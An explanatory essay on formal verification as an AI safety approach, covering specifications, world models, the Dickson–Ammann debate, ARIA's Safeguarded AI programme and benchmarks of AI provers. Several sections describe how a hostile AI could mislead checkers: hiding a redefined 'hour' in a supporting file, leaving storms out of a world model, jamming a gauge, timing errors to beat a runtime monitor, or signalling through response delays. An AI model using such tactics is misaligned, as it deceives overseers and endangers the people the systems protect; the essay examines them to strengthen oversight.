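Buzzard's count for OpenAI's papers, 38 out of 290 or about 13%, measures something different. It counts Lean code that leaves out the main theorem, even if what the code does state is accurate. Neither figure shows how often an AI would misstate a safety rule for a program. A rule about memory access may be easier to translate than a chapter of algebraic geometry, but it lacks the large community of experts who noticed Meta's errors.

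The amount of material is growing faster than people can read it. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that Axiom's agents translated the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages, into 16 million lines of Lean.

### Dogs, memory and terrorists

A mathematician can check a Lean definition against a textbook, but most words in a safety rule have no mathematical definition. The LessWrong reader who raised the dog objection to Omohundro's plan had in mind a colour image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, or about three million numbers. A formula for "dog" would have to calculate from those numbers the probability that a person would see a dog in the image.

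The same reader thought people might be able to specify an object simpler than a dog by describing its shape in three dimensions and working out how it looks from each side. A neural network trained to recognize dogs, written out as a formula, would fill at least thousands of pages. The formula would be precise enough for a generator to prove things about it, but a hostile generator could search for images that the network classifies as dogs and no person would.

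Tegmark and Omohundro want people to write the specifications, starting with properties that are easy to state. Besides forbidden memory access, Omohundro would rule out memory leaks, where a program fails to release memory it no longer needs, and race conditions, where the result depends on which part of a program happens to run first. He proposed a shared specification that all AI-written software would have to meet. Many people could examine it over many years, which wouldn't be possible if every request had a new specification.

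The dog objection doesn't affect rules like these. A stricter rule can sometimes avoid it for machines too. A delivery robot that has to stop for any solid object in its path doesn't need to tell a dog from a cushion, although stopping for harmless objects will slow it down. But "do not help terrorists" has no such substitute, because the same information can help a terrorist or a doctor. Omohundro accepts that rules become more subtle as people refine them.

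Omohundro was answering Peter McCluskey's summary of the plan. McCluskey expected to need an AI to produce the right specification. He thought people could write the rules while AI systems are near human level, but would soon afterwards need something closer to an AI's estimate of what humanity would want if it knew more and thought more clearly. The two views are compatible if they concern different tasks. Engineers can already write rules about memory themselves, but a rule against all serious harm would probably need an AI's help, and people would then have to test what the AI wrote.

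### Testing a specification

Suppose a hospital wants software for a drug pump that must never give a patient more than 10 units in any hour. An AI formalises this as "for every hour on the clock, the total dose is at most 10". This allows the pump to deliver 10 units at 1:55 and another 10 at 2:05, even though it sounds like the original rule.

People can read the formal statement and notice if it differs from what was meant. This works best if the statement is short and uses definitions that others have already examined. Lean has a public benchmark for AI provers that follows this principle. Reviewers examine each problem before it is added, and its statement should use mostly Mathlib definitions, with perhaps a page of additional ones.

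An AI could also translate the formal statement back into English, so that people could compare it with the original rule. Someone might then notice the phrase "for every hour on the clock". But Bastounis and colleagues point out that this translation can be unfaithful too. An AI with access to the original rule might write "in any hour" again.

Another method is to list consequences that ought to follow from the specification and try to prove them. For example, if the patient can't receive more than 10 units in any hour, they can't receive more than 10 in any half-hour. The AI's version doesn't imply this, because it allows the pump to deliver 20 units in ten minutes, so the proof attempt would fail and people would look for the reason. They should also try to prove that the conditions in the specification can all be true at once, which would have exposed the problem with the theorem about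 a prime number equal to 4.

People can also ask someone who hasn't seen the first formalisation to write a second, and then try to prove that the two are equivalent. If the second version covers every period of 60 minutes, whenever it starts, it implies the first, because an hour on the clock is one of those periods. The first doesn't imply the second, because the doses at 1:55 and 2:05 fall in different clock hours but within the same 60 minutes. This method misses mistakes that both versions share. If both writers forget that a patient may be connected to two pumps, the versions can be equivalent and still allow a double dose.

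Finally, people can write deliberately broken programs and check whether the specification rejects them. One might deliver 15 units at once, which the AI's specification forbids. Another might deliver 10 units just before the hour and 10 more just after, which the AI's specification allows. Each broken program that the specification accepts reveals a gap in it. People can also test correct programs, because a specification that rejects them is too strict.

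### When the author wants to mislead

These methods are good at finding honest mistakes, but a hostile AI could write a flawed specification that looks right and passes the tests people are likely to try.

For example, the AI could write "in any hour" in the main statement and define an hour in a supporting file as 3,600 ticks of the pump's clock. If the clock ticks ten times a second, this "hour" lasts six minutes, and the pump can deliver about 100 units in a real hour. A person who reads only the main statement will approve it. People can catch this by reading every definition the statement depends on, which is realistic for a page but not for 5,600 lines.

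Testing the specification on broken programs offers less protection. If the AI can identify in advance which programs people will use, it can make sure the specification rejects exactly those. Keeping the programs secret helps, but the AI can still make the gap very narrow. For example, the specification might allow an overdose only for one particular patient number, which a few hundred broken programs would almost certainly miss. Asking other AIs to review the specification has the same weakness, and Meta's experience suggests that AI reviewers can miss even errors that nobody tried to hide.

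A hostile author can't fake a proof that two formalisations are equivalent, because the kernel checks it. But if two copies of the same AI write the formalisations, both may contain the same deliberate gap. The comparison is reliable if a person writes one of them, but then people could use that version as the specification, and the AI's version would be useful mainly if it made proofs easier.

Consequences are the most reliable check, as long as people write them without using the AI's definitions. The faulty specification for the drug pump would pass the test "no more than 10 units in any half-hour" if half an hour meant half of the AI's "hour". If people instead write "no more than 10 units in any 18,000 ticks", which is half an hour by the pump's clock, the proof fails.

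Once such a consequence is proved, it holds for every output that meets the specification, no matter who wrote the specification or why. The hospital can then rely on the limit of 10 units without trusting the AI's version. But it can rely only on the consequences people wrote down, so these become the real specification. An AI can suggest more, including some nobody would have thought of, and people can adopt any they understand. The proofs don't protect against a danger missing from the list, such as a second pump connected to the same patient.

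## World models written by AI

Even a perfect specification requires a model of the thing it applies to. Unlike a proof, the model describes the world, so only evidence can support it.

The proof about the tank assumed that at most 1 unit of water flows in per step. Suppose the level is 6.9 when a storm brings 4 units. The rule switches the pump on only at 7, so the level rises to 10.9 and the tank overflows. The proof is still valid, but its assumption about inflow was false. The engineers might have learned about storms from rainfall records, but they could not have learned about them from a proof checker.

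People can write the world model for a tank themselves, but Dalrymple and colleagues accept that this may not be possible for an AI that deals directly with human users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems. In that case, an AI has to produce the model. One objection is that this only moves people's trust from the generator to the model's author. That author could mislead people without writing anything odd, by describing the tank, the pump and ordinary rain accurately but leaving out storms. If the generator is a copy of the same AI, it can then propose the rule with threshold 9, which has a valid proof under this model but keeps the tank so full that an inflow of 1.2 can flood it.

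### Dickson's critique and Ammann's reply

Andrew Dickson made the best-known case against relying on such models in his 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, answered him and other critics in 2025 with *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*.

Dickson's main point is that proofs are about symbols, not the world. Engineers used formal verification on the computer system that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars. Their proof ruled out certain bugs, but it didn't cover the physics of the landing or the possibility of a defective transistor in the computer. He expects proofs about AI systems in the physical world to cover, at best, rough approximations of their behavior over short periods.

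Ammann agrees that the guarantee concerns a model, but replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. She wants a *sound overapproximation*, a model that allows for everything that can happen, and possibly for some things that can't. For example, a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees may be right even though it doesn't give the exact temperature. The claim that between 0 and 1 units flow into the tank likewise gives a range instead of an exact value.

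This also answers much of Dickson's worry about data. He argues that a useful model needs detailed measurements of the starting state, and mentions that scientists at Google needed 1.4 petabytes to map a millionth of a human brain. A proof about bounds can need far less data. For example, the proof about the tank holds for any starting level from 0 to 8, so a crude gauge is enough.

It is hard to find a model that is sound and still allows at least one rule to be proved safe. If the engineers allow for an inflow of 4 in every step, no rule is safe, because the pump removes only 2. They could instead assume that the inflow is at most 1, except that one step in any ten consecutive steps may bring up to 4. Then a threshold of 6 works. Before a storm the level is below 7, the storm leaves it below 10, and the pump brings it back below 7 within three steps. The engineers have a usable rule again,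 but they need evidence that two storms never come within ten steps of each other.

One reader who replied to Ammann had attended the workshop where *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* was drafted and had turned down an offer to co-author it. This reader called the claim that sound approximations with any real content are feasible "risible", described the agenda as vaporware and asked for a demonstration. Another reader thought this was unfair because the paper had been out for less than a year.

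The two sides disagree most clearly about biology. Dickson argues that the only way to predict precisely what a new virus does to people is to simulate a whole human body for years, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Ammann replies that a guarantee doesn't need this precision. To show that a virus can't infect people, one could pair each protein it makes with each protein on the surface of human cells and model whether the two could let the virus in. This test is conservative, so it would also reject some helpful gene therapies. She wants to build a much larger system of DNA screening and antibodies on top of it, and admits that this is too hard at present.

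In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that biologists know far too little for this sort of modelling. He says that about 40% of human RNA is unknown, and that some recently discovered RNA assembles itself into rectangles in the gut for no known reason. Nobody can list every relevant interaction when so many of the parts are unknown. Ammann's test also has a gap that doesn't depend on unknown biology. Dickson points out that a gene-editing tool could insert a dangerous sequence into human cells, and such a sequence needs no protein of its own to get in. If a well-meaning expert can leave a mechanism like this out of a short sketch, a hostile author could leave one out of a long model without attracting suspicion.

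Omohundro, who joined the same discussion, would avoid modelling the biology. A biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the proof would only have to show that the synthesis machine makes nothing else. This is much easier to model, but it leaves the hard judgement to the board, and a new drug designed by an AI would have to wait until the board had examined it.

Dickson also says that advocates of the approach mostly hope to guarantee a failure rate of 0%. Martinez Suñe calls this description unfair, because the specification can allow some probability of harm. Ammann gives the example of a proof that a temperature has at most a 1% chance of exceeding 15 degrees. Such a proof can be rigorous, but the probabilities it starts from are part of the world model and need evidence like the rest of the model.

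Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for how the safety guarantee weakens over longer periods. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a policy proved safe for n steps should be safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a thousand steps, this lower bound is only about 37%. Ammann therefore suggests approving a system for a limited time, or pairing it with a simple backup. An advanced controller could run the tank's pump in any way that kept the level where the backup could take over, and the proof would have to cover only the next couple of steps. This doesn't help with the storm, though, because the same model determines where the backup could take over, and at 6.9 the backup would also have had the pump off.

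Dickson also argues that AI is getting better at proofs but has shown much less ability to produce models, and that help on the necessary scale may arrive only with superintelligence, when it would be too late. Ammann expects modelling assistants to develop much as programming assistants did, and cites WorldCoder, an AI agent that describes its surroundings by writing a program. She does not want to automate the work fully, because that would expose people to the AI's mistakes and to *scheming*, in which an AI only pretends to cooperate.

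Finally, Dickson asks how anyone would know that a given machine is the one described in the proof. Ammann would use tamper-resistant hardware and cryptography that ties each certificate to a particular device. This stops someone from swapping certificates, but it can't show that the factory built the device as designed, so someone has to inspect the device.

Ammann and Dickson agree more than they first appear to. Ammann says the approach suits areas that scientists understand well and where small disturbances don't grow out of control, such as electricity grids and supply chains. She doesn't think it is promising for chatbots, or for problems that depend on what individual people do. Dickson thinks verified code for power plants and water treatment would be well worth having. They still disagree about whether such code would make a serious difference to the greatest dangers.

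### Models that people can audit

If an AI writes the world model, the natural precaution is to have experts read it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having language models write *probabilistic programs*, which describe a process in ordinary code that makes some random choices. These programs should be fairly readable, since language models learned from code that people wrote. Dalrymple and colleagues also rank world models by how much safety each kind would offer. The right-hand column below adds what a hostile author could still do.

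| Level | World model | What a hostile author could do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions buried in the training data | Nobody can see the assumptions at all |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can read | Hide an error anywhere in its numbers |
| 2 | A learned source of causal models, tested against models that people made | Agree with the known models and go wrong elsewhere |
| 3 | Causal models, perhaps written with AI, that experts have fully audited | Leave out something the experts don't think of |
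| 4 | A model proved to be a sound simplification of the laws of physics | Misdescribe the equipment or its starting state |
| 5 | None, because the specification holds in every possible world | Nothing, but few useful claims are this general |

At level 3, an expert who reads the tank model will spot a wrong number or a faulty equation. It is harder to notice that the model leaves out storms, because no line mentions them.

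Appel and colleagues guarded well against omissions in their model of a chip by treating any instruction they hadn't described as illegal. The equivalent for a world model is to let anything happen unless a written assumption rules it out. The inflow could then be any amount, and the water level could jump for no reason. To prove anything about the tank, the author would have to add assumptions such as "the inflow is at most 1" and "nothing except the inflow and the pump changes the level". To mislead people, a hostile author would have to state something false rather than leave something out, and an expert could ask for the evidence.

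This works well for a tank, which needs perhaps five assumptions. A hospital or a power grid might need thousands, most of them true and unremarkable, and a false one can be hard to tell from the rest. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for the research programme she directs, that as proofs grow, trust concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them. She wants software that draws people's attention to edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. But if the AI that picks out the doubtful assumptions is a copy of the one that wrote them, people will see only the ones it is willing to show. Ammann concedes part of this in her list of open questions, where she writes that how much AI can help still depends on how aligned and reliable it is.

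People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both readable and highly accurate, so they would list a range of things each person might do and require the proof to cover all of them. That is sensible for pedestrians near a self-driving car, but it is less clear what the range should be for someone reading an AI's advice. When a reader asked Ammann how to write a sound overapproximation of human psychology, another commenter sketched an answer based on a suggestion elsewhere in her reply. Ammann had suggested demanding a proof that the AI's solution is the only correct one, so that the AI can only supply it or decline, which conveys one bit of information. The model could then assume that people are safe from manipulation by fewer than some number of bits. The commenter added that an AI might also send signals through how long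 it takes to answer, and that nobody knows how many bits are safe.

### Testing a model's predictions

People can also test the model like a scientific theory, by comparing its predictions with observations its author has never seen. This catches most honest mistakes. If a model of the tank predicts a level of 6.2 and the level is regularly 6.5, somebody has measured the pump wrongly.

Rare errors are much harder to catch. Suppose the model is wrong in one step out of a million. A test on 100,000 unseen steps has only about a one-in-ten chance of including such a step, and people would need about three million steps without an error to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles safely, and conclude that it probably fails less than once in a million miles. This is generous, since a car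 that fails exactly that often has a 37% chance of passing the test. They also warn that the result may no longer hold if other drivers become more aggressive around such cars.

The engineers can learn more from each test by choosing its conditions deliberately. They could pour 4 units into the tank at once and see whether the level rises by 4. This would show them how the tank responds to a sudden inflow, but not how often sudden inflows happen. Other experiments are too dangerous to run, such as releasing a new virus to find out whether it spreads.

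A hostile author can easily pass all these tests by making the model agree with every measurement anyone has taken and go wrong only in conditions nobody has recorded. For example, the model might be right about the tank until a new dam upstream starts releasing water next spring. Held-out data can't reveal this, because all of it comes from the past. Comparing the model with the published scientific literature, as in level 2, would expose an author who had left out a well-known mechanism, but not one who had discovered something scientists don't know yet.

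For this reason, Ammann and Dalrymple would keep testing after the system is in use. A *runtime monitor* compares what happens with what the model predicted, and hands control to a more cautious system if they differ. Her critic from the workshop thought this was an excellent idea, but pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. That is a fair objection to the word "guarantee" but not to the method, because the proof depends on a condition and the monitor checks whether that condition still holds.

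A monitor helps if its warning comes before the damage. If the inflow rises to 1.1 and then 1.2, the monitor can switch the pump on early, but if it jumps from 1 to 4, the first measurement that contradicts the model is the overflow itself. An author who understood the monitor would choose an error that shows up as a sudden jump.

### Many hypotheses and a bound on harm

The tests so far apply to a single model, which may be confidently wrong in a new situation. An AI could instead keep many competing theories and weight each by how well it has predicted the data. If some theories with a reasonable weight predict disaster, people can reject the output without deciding which theory is true.

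This is the idea behind the Scientist AI proposed by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks and another co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It would be non-agentic, meaning it would pursue no goals in the world. It would only form theories about its data and answer questions with probabilities. People could use those answers to screen the actions of other AIs.

In 2024, Bengio and several colleagues derived bounds on the probability of harm for a system like this. The basic argument is short. Write P(T | D) for the weight of theory T after seeing the data D, and h(T) for the probability that a proposed action causes harm if T is true. The average risk over all the theories is

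H = the sum of P(T | D) × h(T) over every theory T.

Let T* be the true theory. Its own term in this sum can't be larger than the whole sum, so

h(T*) ≤ H / P(T* | D).

Nobody knows which theory is T*, or what weight it has now. But a standard result about probabilities says that the weight of the true theory is unlikely ever to fall far below where it began. With probability at least 1 − δ, it always stays above δ × P(T*), where P(T*) is its weight before any data. This gives

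h(T*) ≤ H / (δ × P(T*)).

This holds only if the true theory is on the list with a starting weight above zero, the data comes from the world that theory describes, and the system calculates the weights correctly. "Harm" must also mean the same thing in every theory.

Suppose the system gives 99% of the weight to a theory without storms, in which the pump rule is harmless, and 1% to a theory in which the tank has a 20% chance of overflowing this week. The average risk is 0.2%, which may look acceptable. If the true theory has a weight of at least 1%, the first bound gives 0.2% / 1%, or 20%, which is the risk the storm theory predicts. A gate with a low risk limit would reject the rule. The second bound is stricter. With a starting weight of 1% and δ at 5%, people have to divide the average risk by 0.0005, so it must be below five in a million for them to conclude that the true risk is below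 1%.

If an author leaves the storm theory off the list, its starting weight is zero and there is no longer any bound. People would see an average risk of 0% and no warning. They could add theories of their own, which is an advantage over a single model, because one person who thinks of storms is enough to get them considered.

Past data can't reveal errors that appear only in future conditions. If two theories have made the same predictions so far, their relative weights are still the ones they started with. Whoever sets those weights therefore decides how seriously to take the possibility that the inflow will rise when the dam opens next spring. The usual policy is to favour simple theories, which gives "the inflow is at most 1" more weight than "the inflow is at most 1 except when the dam opens", even though this is the kind of exception that matters. Always acting on the most pessimistic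 theory that fits the data wouldn't work either. One such theory is that switching the pump on tomorrow will burst the tank, and a gate that blocked every action that some theory of this kind predicted would cause harm would approve nothing.

Exact weights are also usually impossible to compute, so Dalrymple and colleagues would train neural networks to estimate them, and the estimates should approach the right answer as computing power grows. Ammann notes that this gives a weaker guarantee, because the estimate may have missed an important possibility when people stop computing. The estimating network is also one more AI that people have to trust. Building it without goals may well make it less likely to deceive anyone, but people would then be relying on a claim about the AI itself, which checking outputs was meant to avoid.

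### Hidden knowledge and a shared vocabulary

An AI may know things that it doesn't tell people. Researchers call the problem of finding out what it knows *eliciting latent knowledge*, and many plans for AI safety depend on solving it. For instance, a developer could forbid a chatbot to give advice it believes is harmful. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that to verify that the chatbot follows this rule, people would need a reliable way to read its beliefs, which is difficult for a neural network that nobody understands.

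Checking outputs seems to avoid the problem. If people trust the model of the tank, they can accept the pump rule regardless of what the generator believes about it. But they still need a shared vocabulary with the model. The specification requires that the *level* not exceed 10, so something in the model must represent the level.

That is simple when engineers define x as the water level. But an AI that learns its model from sensor data might describe the tank with 4,000 numbers of its own, and somebody would have to work out which combination of them represents the level. A combination that matches the level in every record might actually represent the gauge reading, which agrees with the level as long as the gauge works. The generator could then propose a plan that jams the gauge at 6 and lets the tank overflow, and still prove that "the level" never exceeds 10.

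Dalrymple and colleagues mention specifications written in logic that use small neural networks to connect words such as "harm" to physical states. The networks make it possible to write the specification, but this approach has the same weakness as using a neural network to define a dog.

The problem of hidden knowledge also returns when an AI writes the world model, because the AI could know about the dam and leave it out, even though people need that information. The scheme therefore avoids the problem only where people can judge for themselves whether the model is complete.

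### What ARIA has built

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in 2024 under Dalrymple and runs until the end of 2027. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in the physical economy under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should be used only through such gates.

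In April 2025, nine British teams were working on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One team chose the supply of medicines. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built a library and mathematical models of the processes involved, and is now working with companies on systems to reduce costs and deliver more drugs on time. Some of the facts in a world model have to come from people, because much of what a planner knows about late deliveries isn't written down where an AI could read it.

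The programme changed direction in November 2025. ARIA had planned to award £18 million through a competition to a team that would develop specialised AI for writing models and proofs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and general-purpose AI would probably soon have many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA cancelled the competition shortly before applications closed and moved the money to software tools.

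ARIA later also dropped a second round of projects on physical systems. The first round continues, but new projects are mainly about cybersecurity, and ARIA has given £22 million to eight of them. Dalrymple became an adviser and Ammann took over as director. ARIA says it changed focus because AI progress had disproved the assumption that dangerous AI might not become openly available. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on using gates had become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient.

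Neither of them says that modelling the physical world had failed. Dalrymple says he chose software because results come faster and because power grids and water systems urgently need protection from AI-assisted attacks. His leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for connections between such systems. The change still moves the programme towards problems with small world models. For a firewall, as for the translation from C to Rust, the model mainly has to cover the incoming data and what an attacker can do. An earlier American military programme provides evidence that such small models are enough to be useful. Its verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a helicopter with people on board.

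Ammann wants the tools to eventually include a common language in which people and AIs can combine different kinds of model, such as differential equations for a generator and probabilities for the weather. The tools would also include a database that accepts a theorem only if it comes with a valid proof. Both would make large models easier to build and read.

As a sign of how quickly AI is improving, Ammann cites an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit by itself, a job that would have taken a person between 2 and 17 weeks. An AI that can do this can probably write a long simulator too. But the simulator would be harder to check, because people can compare the new toolkit's results with the old one's on any input, however rare, but have nothing to compare the simulator's results with for a storm that hasn't happened yet.

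## How capable the generator must be

Before a checker can accept anything, somebody has to build the world model, write the specification, and find an output with a proof. AI can help with all three jobs, but each requires different abilities. As of late 2026, AI systems are very good at proving statements that people give them. There is much less evidence that they can write reliable specifications, and hardly any that they can build world models.

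### What proofs cost people

The best-known human effort is the proof of seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the core of an operating system, unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant). In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced a proof, in the proof assistant Isabelle, that the kernel's roughly 8,700 lines of C do what its specification requires. The proof ran to about 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years, of which 9 went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. Designing and writing the kernel took only about 2.2 person-years.

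The proof therefore took about nine times as much work as the program. In *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, an interview with the Brazilian magazine Superinteressante, de Moura recalls that during his years at Microsoft, proving that software had no bugs cost ten times as much as building it, so it was worthwhile only in critical areas such as cryptography.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

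Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995, in 129 pages. Buzzard leads a project to formalise the theorem in Lean, with funding until 2029. By then, the project aims only to reduce the theorem to deep results that mathematicians knew by the late 1980s. In April 2026, according to Superinteressante, Buzzard laughed when asked whether AI would help.

In August, a team of Claude agents wrote a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Anthropic says the proof has 13 million lines and that the agents produced about six billion tokens (word fragments) while writing it. The agents ran on a general-purpose model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. The line count somewhat exaggerates the achievement. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* explains that about 2.5 million of the lines are automatically generated boilerplate,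 and that about a fifth of the lines in the proof files are exact copies of others. The final theorem still rests on 29,511 separate theorems, each with its own proof.

People did very little of the work during the run. They wrote the one-line statement of the theorem, offered encouragement and occasionally set priorities, such as by asking for a certain theorem "to be done soon". But the agents relied on a great deal of earlier human work. They followed a published version of Wiles's argument, used Mathlib, and adapted 106 files from two earlier Lean projects.

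The agents also needed the right software. In the first attempts, they soon lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, describes as a single tree of statements linked by Lean proofs. An agent could look up which statements still needed a proof, search in plain English for useful results, and leave the rest of the project to others. This suggests that how capable a generator must be depends partly on how well people organise its work.

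The Fermat run is strong evidence that AI can carry out a huge proof when the plan is already known, but weaker evidence about whether AI can find the plan. Anthropic contrasts the run with AI-driven work on the Riemann hypothesis, which produced new mathematics. Someone verifying a new program usually has no published proof to follow, but the mathematics is rarely as deep as Wiles's.

Programs also change more often than theorems, and someone has to repair the proof after each change. When the Fermat files moved to newer versions of Lean and Mathlib, 19% of the 29,511 proof files needed individual repairs. An AI can do those repairs, but people who update their software weekly would have to pay for them each time.

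Groups without enormous computers can also use the method. In three days, Anthropic's researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions and Prove2Me to formalise Vinogradov's theorem, that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

### Programs that come with proofs

For software, the generator usually has to write both the program and a proof that it meets a formal specification supplied by a person. Tegmark calls this *vericoding*, in contrast to vibe coding, where people describe a program in ordinary language and accept whatever code the AI writes.

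*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested nine general-purpose models with no special training for the task. Each model usually got five attempts per problem and saw the error messages after each failure. Most problems need fewer than 100 lines of code.

| Language | Best single model | At least one of the nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% | 44.3% |
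| Lean | 17.9% | 26.8% |

Dafny and Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs, pass much of the proof to an automatic solver, which makes the AI's job easier. But people then have to trust the solver, which is far larger than Lean's kernel. The low score in Lean may partly reflect the models' training, which Bursuc and colleagues think included many Lean proofs about mathematics but few about programs.

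*AlgoVeri* found the same pattern on 77 classical algorithms with identical requirements in all three languages. Leading models had success rates of 40.3% in Dafny, 24.7% in Verus and 7.8% in Lean.

Results improved greatly once AI agents could run Lean, read the errors and keep working. CLEVER is a collection of 161 short programming exercises in Lean, in which an AI has to write the specification, the program and the proofs. On Trishul Lab's *CLEVER Leaderboard*, the early systems completed at most one of the 161 exercises (0.6%). *Agentic Proving for Program Verification* reports 98.1% for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. That figure counts only exercises with self-consistent specifications, so the two rates aren't exactly comparable, but this can't explain most of the difference.

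These exercises are small. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (Lwin, 2026) tested agents on 100 statements from real Lean projects, including compilers and circuit libraries. The code already existed, so the agents only had to find proofs. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex solved between 93 and 100 of the statements without special tools, for less than $2 per statement. A gate needs a stricter rule that permits only Lean's three standard axioms, and under that rule they solved between 82 and 89. A proof can break this rule by relying on parts of a project that are themselves unproved.

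The software around the model mattered here too. With the same model and effort setting, the score ranged from 67 to 100 depending on the agent program and the tools available to the model. Lwin works for a company and was testing his own framework, so the results need independent confirmation.

Larger tasks are still difficult. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 43 multi-part software projects with 2,705 specifications in total. One example is a bank's ledger, where a specification requires every new account to start with a balance of zero. The agent can choose how to store the accounts, but its code has to meet all the specifications together.

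The best agent completed 27 of the 43 projects, and 10 were not completed by any agent. On easier projects, the agents benefited from being able to choose simple code that was easy to verify. On harder ones, they changed the code in one place and broke a proof somewhere else. They also tended to work on each specification separately, although they needed to build a shared library of intermediate results. Prove2Me helped the Fermat agents do roughly that.

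None of these agents needed an expert's help during the tests, but experts had prepared them. Ye and colleagues, for example, reviewed every definition and specification by hand. Lwin also describes a much longer proof about a formal logic, with roughly 28,600 lines in 233 files. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote it, but a person restored the work after technical failures and gave strategic advice.

A verified program can also be useless. *AxDafny* (2026) describes an AI system that writes verified Dafny programs for competitive programming problems. On 100 problems of medium difficulty, the system produced 52 verified programs, but only 6 of them passed the ordinary tests. Another 44 ran out of time and 2 ran out of memory. If a specification requires the shortest route through a city but doesn't limit the running time, a program that tries every possible route meets it. A program that runs too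 slowly could also be unsafe if it controlled a car's brakes.

### Why an unreliable prover can be enough

The generator doesn't have to succeed often, because people need only one valid proof and can discard the failures. Suppose each attempt to prove a statement has a 5% chance of success, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 90 attempts succeeds is then 99%. If each attempt costs a dollar, all 90 cost $90, which is a reasonable price for a proof about a critical program.

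But real attempts aren't independent. An AI that lacks the idea a proof needs may fail a thousand times in the same way. More attempts would probably help with many of the problems in Bursuc and colleagues' test, but may do little for the 10 projects in *Vero* that went unsolved.

The checker also makes the generator's false beliefs much less harmful. During the Fermat run, one agent reviewed and approved a false lemma. Another agent found a counterexample by working out a particular case. Without the counterexample, the agents would have wasted time trying to prove the lemma, but Lean wouldn't have accepted a proof. People can therefore use a generator that is often wrong, as long as the statement they want proved is the right one.

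### Specifications and world models

Writing that statement takes a different ability. Whoever writes it has to understand what people want and think of ways an output could meet the wording and still do harm. A kernel can't grade the statement, so it is also hard to measure whether an AI is good at writing one.

The most encouraging result is on the CLEVER benchmark, where *Agentic Proving for Program Verification* rates 98.8% of Claude Code's specifications as "arguably valid". CLEVER's stricter test requires a proof that the AI's specification is equivalent to one that people wrote, and 81.3% passed it on the part of the benchmark without errors. Some of the rest may be good specifications that the agent couldn't prove equivalent. However, both figures are for exercises like sorting a list, where programmers agree on the correct answer.

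Less encouraging evidence comes from Bursuc and colleagues, who used language models to translate many of their specifications from another formal language or from ordinary language. They inspected a random sample of the problems for which models had produced valid proofs, and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were bad translations. Newer models probably do better than the 2025 models they used, but flaws in about a quarter of specifications are a serious problem for a gate whose safety depends on the specification.

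AI can help people find some of these mistakes. In *Vero*, an agent can report a suspected error by submitting a proof that no program can meet the specification, or that the supplied code violates it. Ye and colleagues found several errors this way that they had missed in their own review. But the method works best on specifications that require too much. If a specification requires too little, the agent can meet it without exposing the error.

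The Fermat run avoided the problem almost entirely. The agents wrote tens of thousands of intermediate statements, but people settled the final one in advance, and it concerns only whole numbers and powers. If an intermediate statement was too weak, the agents couldn't use it to reach the final theorem. A safety specification is itself the final statement, so no later step would fail if it were too weak.

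Building a world model requires knowledge of the part of the world being modeled. The agents in these tests hardly needed a world model for most of the software, because a compiler or a ledger is already an exact mathematical object. A model of a hospital or a power grid depends on facts that may be missing from the AI's training data, and success at proving theorems is little evidence that the AI knows those facts.

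ARIA (2025) originally planned for frontier AI and human experts to build the world model and the specifications together. In May 2026, when proof-writing agents were already doing very well on small programs, Ammann still listed tools for this joint work among her programme's goals. She also wanted software to help people put into words knowledge that is incomplete or spread across several organisations. Building world models and specifications has no equivalent of a Lean benchmark, where anyone can count the answers the kernel accepts. Testing a world model's predictions is slower and can miss rare errors.

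### The capability dilemma

If a weak AI can generate the proofs, the scheme takes few resources and people should already be using it widely. If only a strong AI can, developers have to build the dangerous system before they have the proofs, and they have to train and run it safely until then.

The first half of the dilemma isn't very worrying yet, because the ability is so new. In January, *Running Claude Opus 4.5 on the Verina Benchmark* (2026) tested a leading general model on proofs about programs in Lean and concluded that such models weren't great at this without extra help. By October, Lwin was reporting nearly perfect scores on proofs from real projects, but few companies redesign how they write software within nine months.

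Even when proofs are easy to produce, verifying software also takes other work. Most existing programs have no formal specification, and somebody has to decide what one should require. If verified software is still rare several years from now, even for simple rules about memory or access to data, that would be good evidence that producing proofs was never the main obstacle.

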